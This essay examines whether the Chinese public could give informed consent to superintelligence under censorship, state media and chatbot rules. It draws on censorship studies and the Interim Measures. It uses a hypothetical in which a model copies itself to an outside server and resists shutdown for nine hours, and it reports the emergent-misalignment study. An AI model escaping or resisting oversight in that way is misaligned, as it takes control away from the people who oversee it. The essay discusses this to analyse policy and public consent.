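# Censorship, state media and informed public consent to advanced AI in China

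## Informed public consent and the Chinese information system

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released a short public appeal titled *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in".

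More than 800 people had signed by the time of the release, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The count was almost 65,000 when the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* went out to newsletter subscribers. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Two prominent Chinese computer scientists also signed: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu.

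About one person in six lives in China, and Chinese companies train some of the world's strongest AI models. The Chinese government controls the press, regulates what chatbots may answer and presents AI as a source of national strength. A survey might well find that most Chinese people favour building superintelligence. Whether their support would satisfy the Statement depends on what "buy-in" means and whether they had a fair chance to form a different opinion.

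Superintelligence is AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble has nearly the same definition. Hardin (2026) used a looser one, "most" cognitive tasks, in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts beyond effective human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, relays a warning from the International AI Safety Report about systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

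### Whose support counts, and how to measure it

The Statement does not answer either question. If each country decides for itself, Chinese public opinion applies only to Chinese laboratories. If every country's public must agree, the Chinese public has a veto. If the world's population votes as one body, about a sixth of the votes are Chinese. The Statement also sets no threshold for "strong" and does not specify whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature would be enough.

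This vagueness immediately started an argument, which the blogger thezvi collected in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any detailed version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

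Tegmark seems right that people can declare a shared aim before they agree on the rules. But legislators did eventually have to pick an age, and somebody would have to pick the public whose support counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out one version of the rules. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Their treaty would forbid the largest AI training runs and be overseen by an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. They insist on Chinese participation because a halt that covers only some countries would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

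Governments make the decisions in that design. If negotiators added the Statement's second condition to it, Beijing would presumably report on behalf of the Chinese public, and the other members would have to decide whether to believe the report. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the parties, so they rely on verification. AI chips are well suited to this because they are expensive, specialised and countable, but opinions are much harder to inspect.

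The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives some indication of how the organisers would gauge informed public consent. Shortly before the launch, the institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. It gave them brief descriptions of the key terms, asked about benefits as well as risks, and measured how well they understood the subject. Of those surveyed, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until developers could prove it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

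Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That number includes everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", even people with no view. The same survey therefore gives opposition of 64% or 95%, depending on which answers one counts. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission and added, "We did", although the institute had surveyed only Americans.

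### From medical consent to public consent

People can also strongly support something they are badly informed about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, recalls hearing remarks there such as "We need to sell the public on AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about the human level across most tasks.) The worry was that an angry public would not let OpenAI build it. A good enough sales campaign could win public support in any country, whether or not the country has censorship.

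The Statement's second condition does not include the word "informed". But the condition would protect nobody if any effective campaign could meet it, and a more demanding reading fits Bengio's comment on signing that the public needs "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future. Medicine has the best-developed account of what such a reading would require.

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set out the theory of informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Writers on the subject commonly divide informed consent into five elements. Before an operation, for example, the surgeon tells the patient about the risks and alternatives (disclosure), and the patient takes them in (understanding). Nobody threatens or tricks her (voluntariness), she is capable of making the decision (competence), and she gives her permission (consent).

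Faden and Beauchamp judge informed consent mainly by the patient's state of mind. A patient who misunderstands a full disclosure and then signs the form has satisfied the hospital's rules, but she has not, in their sense, authorised the operation. A patient who already knows the facts can give informed consent without any disclosure. They require substantial, though not perfect, understanding and freedom from control by others.

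They also sort influences by how far each one controls a person. Persuasion by reasons leaves the person free to choose, while coercion, a credible threat that she cannot reasonably resist, removes that freedom. Much of what falls between the two is manipulation, which includes managing what a person knows so that she sees only some of her options. On this account, withholding information damages voluntariness as well as understanding. A censored reader may feel entirely free even though someone else has limited the options she knows about.

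A public differs from a patient in ways that matter. One patient's refusal stops the operation, whereas one citizen's refusal is a single voice among many, and the majority's decision binds the people who lost. Competence needs different handling too. It is safest to presume that adult citizens are competent to judge public policy, because the alternative is to let officials decide who is fit to hold an opinion. With those changes, the medical elements become four tests for a public:

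1. Access: people can reach serious arguments both for and against building superintelligence.
2. Understanding: people can understand those arguments.
3. Free judgement: people make up their minds without coercion or manipulation.
4. Effective refusal: people can say no, and their refusal changes what happens.

Access concerns ordinary readers. An argument that circulates only in English or only among specialists is out of reach for most of the Chinese public, even if no one has banned it. A public that heard only warnings of extinction would fail the access test, as would one that heard only promises.

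Informed consent does not require an engineering degree, but people do need some grasp of what developers propose to build, what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it. A definition can mislead them about this even if nobody lies. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop "autonomous consciousness". The Statement defines it by performance, without reference to consciousness. A reader who thinks conscious machines are impossible could dismiss Zeng's warning, even though an unconscious system that outperforms everyone would still be a risk. If a poll used the word "superintelligence" without defining it, respondents in Beijing and Chicago might have different things in mind.

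Free judgement is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, because successful manipulation leaves people sincerely convinced. Effective refusal is easier to check, and the American case looks weak here too. In the institute's survey, 64% also wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, but the companies carried on. Americans could refuse publicly, but this had little effect. Lawmakers have since opened a possible route to making refusal effective. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced legislation for a ban, and that Alex Sobel introduced a bill for the same purpose in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026.

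The tests can therefore be met to different degrees, and it would be unfair to require only China to meet them fully. A commenter on thezvi's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had public buy-in beforehand, and probably few did. The case for seeking consent first with superintelligence rests on the claim that a mistake could be permanent. People who reject that claim will find the requirement excessive in any country.

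### Censorship, propaganda and framing

Three kinds of influence affect access and free judgement, and they are easy to confuse. A hypothetical news story helps to distinguish them. Suppose a new model being tested at a laboratory in Hangzhou copies itself to an outside server, and the engineers need nine hours to shut the copy down. Forty Chinese scientists then publish a letter asking the company to stop training larger models.

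Censorship means preventing, removing or punishing expression, or making it harder to reach. It occurs when an official tells editors not to cover a story from Hangzhou, when a platform deletes posts that link to a letter, or when police summon an engineer who leaked news. If the platform also moves the remaining posts to the tenth page of its search results, that is censorship too, even though a determined reader could still find the letter.

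Propaganda is organised communication that aims to make people believe or feel what its sponsor wants. In this version, state outlets cover the incident for a week. They report that national engineers tamed a runaway machine in nine hours, faster than any foreign laboratory could have. Nobody has deleted anything, and the nine-hour figure is accurate. The campaign works by repeating the story and attaching the same flattering conclusion each time. Propaganda can therefore consist largely of true statements.

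Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, interests and remedies stand out and others drop from view. A newspaper could accurately report the escape, the nine hours and the letter under a headline about the shortage of imported chips that drove the laboratory to rent outside servers. That frame presents foreign export controls as the cause and a stronger domestic chip industry as the remedy, and the scientists' request to stop appears only in the last paragraph. Every journalist frames, since nobody can report an event without selecting from it. One newspaper's frame does limited harm where readers can find others, but much more where censors have removed them.

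Zeng's interview in China Daily shows how hard the three can be to tell apart. The editor's note above it describes an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on superintelligence, but the published excerpts don't mention the letter's second condition, public support. This omission is at most a matter of framing, though a reader might suspect censorship in a country where the public gets no competitive vote. Free reporting evidently drops the second condition too. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the scientific condition alone, and Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, summed it up as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, without mentioning the public. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* carried the full sentence, so including it was hardly difficult.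 Calling the China Daily omission censorship would require evidence of an instruction, a deletion or a consistent pattern across many Chinese reports.

### Facts, arguments and other people's opinions

A citizen subject to these influences may not know the facts, such as the escape in Hangzhou. She may know the facts but not the arguments against the official course, or know both but not what her fellow citizens think. These gaps are worth distinguishing because a government can restrict one kind of information while leaving the others fairly open.

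The official course is to keep developing AI while managing its risks. On 16 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about calls from the heads of American AI companies to slow down. The spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the discussion as fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition that only gets in the way of sensible global governance, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*, 2026). Yet seven months earlier Zeng had told a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it is better "to slow down a bit" than to rush into something irreversible. State media can evidently publish an argument for slowing down. But Zeng tied his to praise for China's governance proposals, and China Daily published it in English, so the interview doesn't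 show what Chinese-language readers see or whether a blunter critic would get the same space.

Knowledge of other people's opinions is the least obvious of the three, but the Statement's organisers said their purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A public count of signatures helps produce this because each visitor can see that thousands of others have already taken the risk of signing.

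Suppose a woman in Chengdu has read about the Hangzhou escape, followed the scientists' reasoning and privately decided that they are right. The comment section under the article is closed, and she has seen no petition or poll. She concludes that hardly anyone agrees with her and tells an interviewer that she supports the national programme. She has access to the information and understands it, and her judgement may be sound, but she sees no point in refusing consent. If millions of people reason as she does, a survey will record strong support from a public that is privately opposed. The same result could also come from millions of sincere supporters, and the survey total alone would not show which was the case.

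Four kinds of organisation do most to decide what information reaches the Chinese public. The Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department sets the political line for the media and instructs editors. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. State media, mainly People's Daily, the Xinhua news agency and the broadcaster CCTV, produce the official account that other outlets repeat. Private platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin carry much of what people read and watch. They use their own staff and software to remove posts because the law holds them responsible for what users publish.

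## How news and online speech are controlled

In mid-January 2026, the Chinese state outlets Xinhua, China News Service and Science and Technology Daily reported a study in *Nature* about a fault in language models called emergent misalignment. After the researchers trained finished models further on a small set of harmful examples, the models gave dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. The fault appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen-2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. But the outlets' articles implied that the researchers had tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. None mentioned Qwen, according to Colville in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, a newsletter from the China Media Project.

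Readers of those reports learned from the state about a real danger, but not that Chinese models share it. Facts can be lost in this way at several points between publication in a foreign journal and a reader's phone in China, and only some of those points involve a ban.

### From a foreign journal to a Chinese phone

A reader in China who looks for the original has to go through the Great Firewall, the filtering equipment at the points where Chinese networks connect to the rest of the world. It gives out false addresses for forbidden sites, drops traffic to listed servers and breaks connections in which it detects a forbidden site's name. It blocks Google, YouTube, X, Facebook and Wikipedia, as well as the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC. *Nature*'s site generally loads, so a Chinese scientist with good English can read the paper, but a general reader cannot open an article in one of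 the blocked news outlets that would explain it.

She could use a VPN, a program that disguises her traffic and routes it through another country. But the state allows only VPNs it has approved, and police sometimes fine people for using others. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), a campaign group, reported in July that the authorities were developing new ways to identify such tools.

Most people never look for the original source and wait for a Chinese outlet to cover it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Internet News Information Services*, in force since June 2017, require a licence to publish news online, including on websites, apps, public accounts and livestreams. "News" here means reports and comment on sudden events and on public matters, including politics, the economy, and military and foreign affairs. Only official news organisations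 and companies they control can get a licence for original reporting. Private investors may not take part in gathering or editing news.

That definition allows an active technology press. Specialist outlets such as QbitAI and 36Kr regularly write about foreign models, and a post explaining emergent misalignment to programmers is hardly political news. An essay asking whether the government should stop companies from training such models is much closer to comment on public affairs, and its author has to guess whether an official would treat it that way.

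Commercial portals such as Sina and Tencent rely heavily on reprinted news, which may come only from sources the CAC approves. The CAC's October 2021 list named 1,358 outlets, about four times as many as its 2016 list, but dropped Caixin, a financial magazine known for its investigations. Portals must also preserve the headline's meaning and name the source, so that officials can trace every copy. These rules help small omissions spread without anyone issuing an order. When Xinhua leaves Qwen out of an article, every portal that reprints the article leaves Qwen out too.

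When officials want a story treated in a particular way, they send editors directives. China Digital Times, a website based in California, collects leaked directives. In April 2014 the CAC's predecessor told websites to delete three articles and not to "hype" a fourth, about a glut of unsold housing in the town of Haining. Another order, translated by China Digital Times (2013), told the media to use Xinhua's copy on a former railways minister's conviction for bribery, without comment or detailed reports of their own. During the Henan floods of July 2021, officials asked for coverage to shift to "post-disaster recovery", according to VOA (2021).

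Journalists sometimes receive these orders by word of mouth, so the published wording may be inexact. China Digital Times checks each order against what official media then published. Freedom House's *With a Constant Stream of Media Directives, China’s Leaders Micromanage the News* draws on more than 300 directives from November 2012 to May 2014. It notes that observers of Chinese media generally find the directives credible because coverage often changes to match them. Nobody outside the system knows what share of directives leaks.

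Under the Cybersecurity Law, a platform that finds forbidden content in users' posts must stop it from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it. Amendments in force since January 2026 raise the maximum fine for failing to do so to 10 million yuan. The Cyberspace Administration of China's content rules of March 2020 also require platforms to curb "undesirable" material, such as sensational headlines. A company risks a fine or a suspension if it leaves up a forbidden post but loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless one, so it has good reason to delete more than the law requires.

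*乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (Radio Free Asia, 2026) examines a leaked archive of 718 orders that regulators sent to the video platform LeTV between March 2017 and March 2020. The regulators kept separate counts of posts that LeTV had taken down and posts it had stopped before publication. Some orders demanded samples, screenshots and details of who had posted the material. A former platform employee told the American-funded broadcaster that staff turned each order into keywords, instructions for human reviewers or a special clean-up. The subjects ranged from Xi Jinping and Tibet to the film star Fan Bingbing's tax case. Radio Free Asia does not list AI among them, but the archive ends well before chatbots became popular.

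In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) describe setting up their own forum inside China to learn how websites censor posts. They bought standard forum software, kept the site closed to outsiders and learned from the suppliers' support staff how to satisfy the government. When someone submits a post, the software either publishes it at once or holds it for review, often because it contains a listed keyword. Human censors usually read held posts within a day or two and check published ones within about 24 hours. They can delete a post or block the whole account.

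The support staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. King and colleagues used this ratio to estimate that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors. A talk King gave the same year, *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (2014), put the total at about 200,000, including government workers. Both estimates are more than a decade old.

Users know that someone may be reading what they write. Platforms must verify users' real identities, and people who lose an account can lose years of contacts or their livelihood. Police also contact some users. In January 2020, officers in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues in a private chat about a new disease, and his case later appeared in the LeTV orders. An engineer who noticed something alarming in an AI laboratory would have reason to fear similar treatment.

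Self-censorship is very hard to measure because people who decide to keep quiet leave no record of it. Qwen's absence is a small example. It could be due to an order, a cautious reporter, national pride or carelessness, and the three articles do not show which.

### Criticism is safer than organising

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, tested the assumption, then common among scholars, that Chinese censors mainly delete criticism of the government. Their software downloaded millions of posts in 85 subject areas from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before the censors could get to them, and later checked which ones had disappeared. The researchers looked for sudden surges in discussion of a subject and traced each surge to an event.

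They then asked whether the event had collective-action potential, meaning that messages about it could help people organise for or against the government. An event qualified if it involved a protest or an organised crowd, concerned someone who had led protests before, or stirred nationalist feelings that had brought people onto the streets in the past.

Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet blocks, summarises the results. When an event could lead to collective action, the share of posts that censors deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points over the usual rate for that subject. It fell by 1 point for policy debates and by 4 for other news. During collective-action events, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they attacked or supported the state. On other subjects, they deleted about 10% of either kind.

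The arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011 led to a surge of posts and a sharp rise in deletions. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* contrasts this with a surge of discussion about the one-child policy, during which censorship hardly changed. Censors also targeted posts that had nothing to do with politics but were prompting crowds to act. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to the shops.

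With this method, the researchers could not see posts that software had stopped before publication. The 2014 study addressed this with an experiment. PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* describes how assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites, wrote 1,200 original posts and randomly assigned the different types of post to accounts. Two-thirds of the sites used automatic review, which was bad at identifying what the government wanted removed, so human censors had to correct it. The experiment still found the same overall pattern as before. Posts that criticised top leaders survived, as did posts about Tibet and Xinjiang when no protest was under way.

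A leak from Weibo supports the theory too. In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper Southern Weekly were protesting because officials had altered its New Year editorial. Weibo managers told their censors to remove posts that attacked the provincial propaganda chief or called for his resignation, but said "ordinary negative posts" could stay, according to logs obtained by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2016).

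Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, doubt that censors are so tolerant of criticism. They point out that the Chinese government sometimes invites public comment on its plans. If many of the policy debates in the 2013 sample took place during such consultations, censors were tolerating criticism that the government had asked for, and they might treat unwelcome criticism differently. This seems a serious objection to the observational study, but it has less force against the experiment, in which the researchers wrote the critical posts themselves.

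*Dilemma of criticism*, a study of media censorship, quotes a rival account by the political scientist Tai, who holds that the Party tends to "ban news that directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". The two explanations may apply to different material. A damaging newspaper investigation carries more authority than an angry post, so officials could reasonably fear the investigation but tolerate the post. In *Who Not What* (2021), Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller argue from leaked Weibo documents that censors also consider who is speaking, and watch influential users most closely.

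The age of the evidence worries me less than its critics for policy complaints and more for criticism of leaders.

 

The posts in both studies date from 2011 to 2013, around the time Xi Jinping took power. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) calls press controls under him the tightest since the late 1970s, except perhaps for the three years after the Tiananmen massacre. The LeTV regulators' standing template for material about Xi covered his relatives, discussion of his policies and even veiled allusions to him. That is hard to reconcile with the 2014 finding that censors allow criticism of top leaders.

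Applied to AI, the theory predicts that censors would leave up a gloomy essay about extinction or a complaint that companies are reckless, but remove a call to gather outside a laboratory in Hangzhou. It is harder to predict how they would treat a Chinese version of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, with its public count of signatures. King and colleagues found that censors tolerated collective action that stayed entirely online, but a list of thousands of people who want the government to change course could easily lead to collective action offline.

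### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, explains why these controls work despite their many gaps. She distinguishes fear, which deters people with the threat of punishment; friction, which makes information slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach; and flooding, which buries information under other material.

Controlling a whole population through fear takes a lot of resources, and visible punishment draws attention to whatever the government wants to hide. Roberts argues that officials therefore use fear mainly against journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction is enough for almost everyone else. When a page won't load, a reader usually gives up and reads something else, and may well blame the network.

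Friction works less well when it suddenly takes away something people enjoy. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users got VPNs to keep sharing photographs, then used them to reach Twitter, Facebook and political news they had never looked for before. Few people anywhere read daily about AI risk or the control of superintelligence, so few would go to any trouble to regain access if censors blocked it.

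Flooding also depends on people's limited attention. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media posts a year that appear to come from ordinary people (reported in Powell, 2016). They extrapolated from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office, so the total is uncertain. The people who write these posts seldom argue with critics. They cheer for the country or change the subject, often in bursts at moments when people might organise.

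Friction and flooding mostly affect ordinary readers, the readers who matter for the access test. A determined reader in Chengdu with a VPN, good English and a few free hours can still find almost any argument about superintelligence.

### What happened when students got free access

In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether unblocking websites would be enough to overcome censorship. Starting in late 2015, they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave some of them a free tool for bypassing the Great Firewall and compared them with students who did not get one.

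Free access on its own changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. For four months, Chen and Yang also sent some students quizzes, with small cash rewards for answers that were easier to find in the foreign press. These students began to read foreign news regularly and continued after the rewards stopped.

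Reading uncensored news taught the students more about events that censors had hidden. It also made them trust the Chinese government less, feel more pessimistic about the economy and value uncensored news more highly. Only a little of what they learned reached their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that the censorship system could survive even if a large number of citizens had free access to uncensored news, because demand for it was so low and so little of it spread from person to person.

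The students' low demand for uncensored news was at least partly a product of the controls, though a defender of the Chinese system could say that they had the chance to read it and were not interested. They could hardly judge the value of news they had never seen, and their interest lasted once they had tried it.

The experiment also counts against a simple version of the critics' case, that opening the firewall would quickly give China an informed public. In countries with a free press, too, many people ignore coverage of AI that they could read at any time. However, elite students in 2017 may not resemble the wider population, and Chen and Yang tested interest in political news rather than in AI. A worker who fears losing his job to AI might read about it without a cash reward.

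### What AI adds to censorship

Human reviewers could not keep up as China's online population passed a billion. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI to scan text, pictures and video in real time, according to *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes that discussion of the subject spiked on Chinese platforms, which then suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. It stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

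Large language models could make this kind of filtering far more precise. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for a model to sort sensitive content into 38 categories. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, said that a model trained on such instructions would make state control more efficient and finer-grained. Nobody has established who built the dataset, so it is evidence that someone planned such a system but does not prove that any particular platform uses one.

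Law thinks AI censorship has a built-in weakness, which scholars call the authoritarian data problem. An AI censor learns from examples of forbidden speech. The harder a state represses such speech, the fewer examples there are to learn from, and people who do speak out turn to puns, homophones and private references. Posts from foreign social media are a poor substitute because people write differently there, so AI makes the first pass and human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. Law also points to the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, where people held up blank sheets of paper, a tactic no keyword list could have anticipated.

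He is probably too hopeful about the puns. Modern language models are trained on vast amounts of text from outside China and can often work out a coded phrase from its context, which older classifiers could not. The data problem may also matter less for AI than for most subjects. People who discuss superintelligence use ordinary technical words and have no tradition of coded slang, so a censor ordered to find them would have little trouble.

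A language model can usually distinguish a worker who complains that AI took his job from one who invites colleagues to strike over it, which a keyword filter cannot do. A government that wants to hear complaints but prevent protests could use this ability to allow more complaints while catching more calls to protest, so better filters need not mean more deletions. Public discussion would then look freer, although organising would be harder than before.

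The authorities also want AI to produce content. Lingua Sinica reports that in March 2026 the CAC helped run a media forum in Henan on "Positive Energy Production and Dissemination". "Positive energy" is the Party's term for uplifting material, and AI-generated text and video would make it easier to flood the internet with it.

### Jobs, robotaxis and car crashes

AI is already causing some harms in China, and how officials treat discussion of them is the best available guide to how they might treat discussion of larger ones. Jobs are the most sensitive topic. In an informal survey described in Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Chinese AI policy advisers ranked employment sixth out of seven risks in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Only about a dozen people took part, but policy documents also show growing concern about employment.

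The official press discusses the threat AI poses to workers quite openly. On 11 June 2026 the Workers' Daily, the newspaper of the official trade union federation, warned against letting a few employers use AI to undermine workers' rights. It called for unions and workers' representatives to have more say over algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *AI wave sparks alarm in China with call to protect worker rights*. Ordinary workers speak up too. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, told the Associated Press under his own name that he had lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could replace programmers (Chan and Fu, 2026, *Workers in China worry over being replaced*).

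The State Council, China's cabinet, also responded with policy on 23 October 2026, telling local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. According to *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), officials had not called so unequivocally for slower adoption before. In an 18-point plan, the State Council also calls for job-risk assessments of high-impact AI projects and urges employers to give affected workers advance notice (Zhang and Fan, 2026, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*). Zhang and Fan's article appeared in Caixin, the magazine that portals are not allowed to reprint.

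Officials are less comfortable with public anxiety. In a commentary translated by Sheehan, "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable", Science and Technology Daily asked platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. This guidance was given openly, and it could be good advice, since much of this content exists to sell courses.

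Tseng (2026), in *CCP Tightens Media Censorship as Economic Woes Deepen*, writes that propaganda officials have secretly told newsrooms to treat graduate unemployment and economic weakness as sensitive. The report comes from The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Party, relies on unnamed journalists and does not concern AI. It is unconfirmed but plausible, since the national statistics bureau openly suspended its youth unemployment figures in August 2023 after they reached a record high.

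Robotaxis are the clearest example of a public argument. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. On 7 July one of Baidu's driverless cars hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the dispute became a top trending topic. Sixth Tone, a state-backed outlet in Shanghai, covered fears about both safety and jobs in *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. *自动驾驶出行服务的公众关切与研究展望* later analysed 1,809 popular comments from social media and found socioeconomic impact among the four main themes. The sample shows that worries about livelihoods stayed online, but it cannot show what censors removed because the researchers could collect only the comments that were left.

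Sheehan also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, hailing robotaxis in large numbers and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working. He searched for a record of this and found none. He leaves open whether censors removed the evidence or the strike never happened. The collective-action theory predicts that censors would delete posts about such a strike, but a false rumour would also leave no record.

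About 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan's traffic in March 2026, and an official statement confirmed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure'* (2026). The government responded to this public failure of a prominent Chinese AI system by slowing the industry down. It suspended new robotaxi licences, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported.

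The press was just as open about a fatal crash in Anhui province on 29 March 2025, which involved a Xiaomi SU7 electric car with its driver-assistance system switched on. China Daily quoted one victim's father demanding "a more detailed explanation" from the company, and Caixin Global (2025) published an investigation that mentioned a similar fatal crash in 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators tightened the rules on promoting and using driver assistance. In September 2025 the industry ministry, the CAC and other agencies began a three-month campaign against abuses in online discussion of cars. The campaign covered both false advertising by manufacturers and malicious attacks on them, and a company could try to have honest criticism treated as a malicious attack.

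Two national campaigns by the CAC in 2025 related more closely to AI. One began in April and targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning apps, unlabelled synthetic content, impersonation and AI-written rumours. In June the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. These deletions are confirmed, but they were of harmful uses of AI, and the campaign did not target people who warn about the technology.

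The other campaign, which began in September and lasted two months, targeted content that "maliciously" stirs up negative emotions, including posts that spread panic, hostility between groups or the idea that hard work is useless. The CAC singled out people who pose as experts and sell courses by playing on anxieties about employment or education. A platform could apply such broad language to a despairing post about AI and jobs, or to a video arguing that superintelligence will kill everyone, though no confirmed case of either is known.

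No leaked directive, confirmed deletion or known CAC campaign concerns warnings about catastrophic AI risks such as extinction or loss of control, either. Leaks cover only part of what officials order, and few people have looked specifically for censorship of these warnings, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that censors leave the subject alone and no evidence that they suppress it.

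## The rules on what generative AI may say

A reader who wants to know more about AI risk than the news reports can ask a chatbot, which will explain the subject in plain Chinese and answer follow-up questions. Weibo has to remove its users' forbidden posts, but Chinese law holds a chatbot company responsible for every answer as its producer, much like a publisher with its books.

That duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other agencies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an American database of AI laws, has an English translation of all 24 articles.

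### What the Interim Measures require

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values. It then lists what the service must not produce. The list begins with content that would "incite subversion of state power", in the wording of Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a law firm's translation. It goes on to content that does any of the following:

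- incites people to overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
- spreads false and harmful information.

The rest of Article 4 deals with discrimination, intellectual property, unfair competition, privacy and accuracy. Most of that would look familiar in other countries.

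Article 2 limits these rules to services for the public in mainland China. A company, university or research institute that builds a model and keeps it in-house is exempt. This exemption makes sense for a law about public speech, but it would also cover a superintelligence kept in-house. A laboratory could train a system far more capable than any chatbot on the market, and the Measures would not require it to notify anyone until it offered the system to the public.

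Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. This category is wide because a general chatbot can influence opinion on almost anything. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes filing as a hurdle that every legally launched model must clear by meeting the CAC's standards.

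Officials also test the models themselves. In July 2024, *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reported that the government was reviewing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies by asking them about sensitive politics and Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months, according to The Decoder, which drew on Financial Times reporting.

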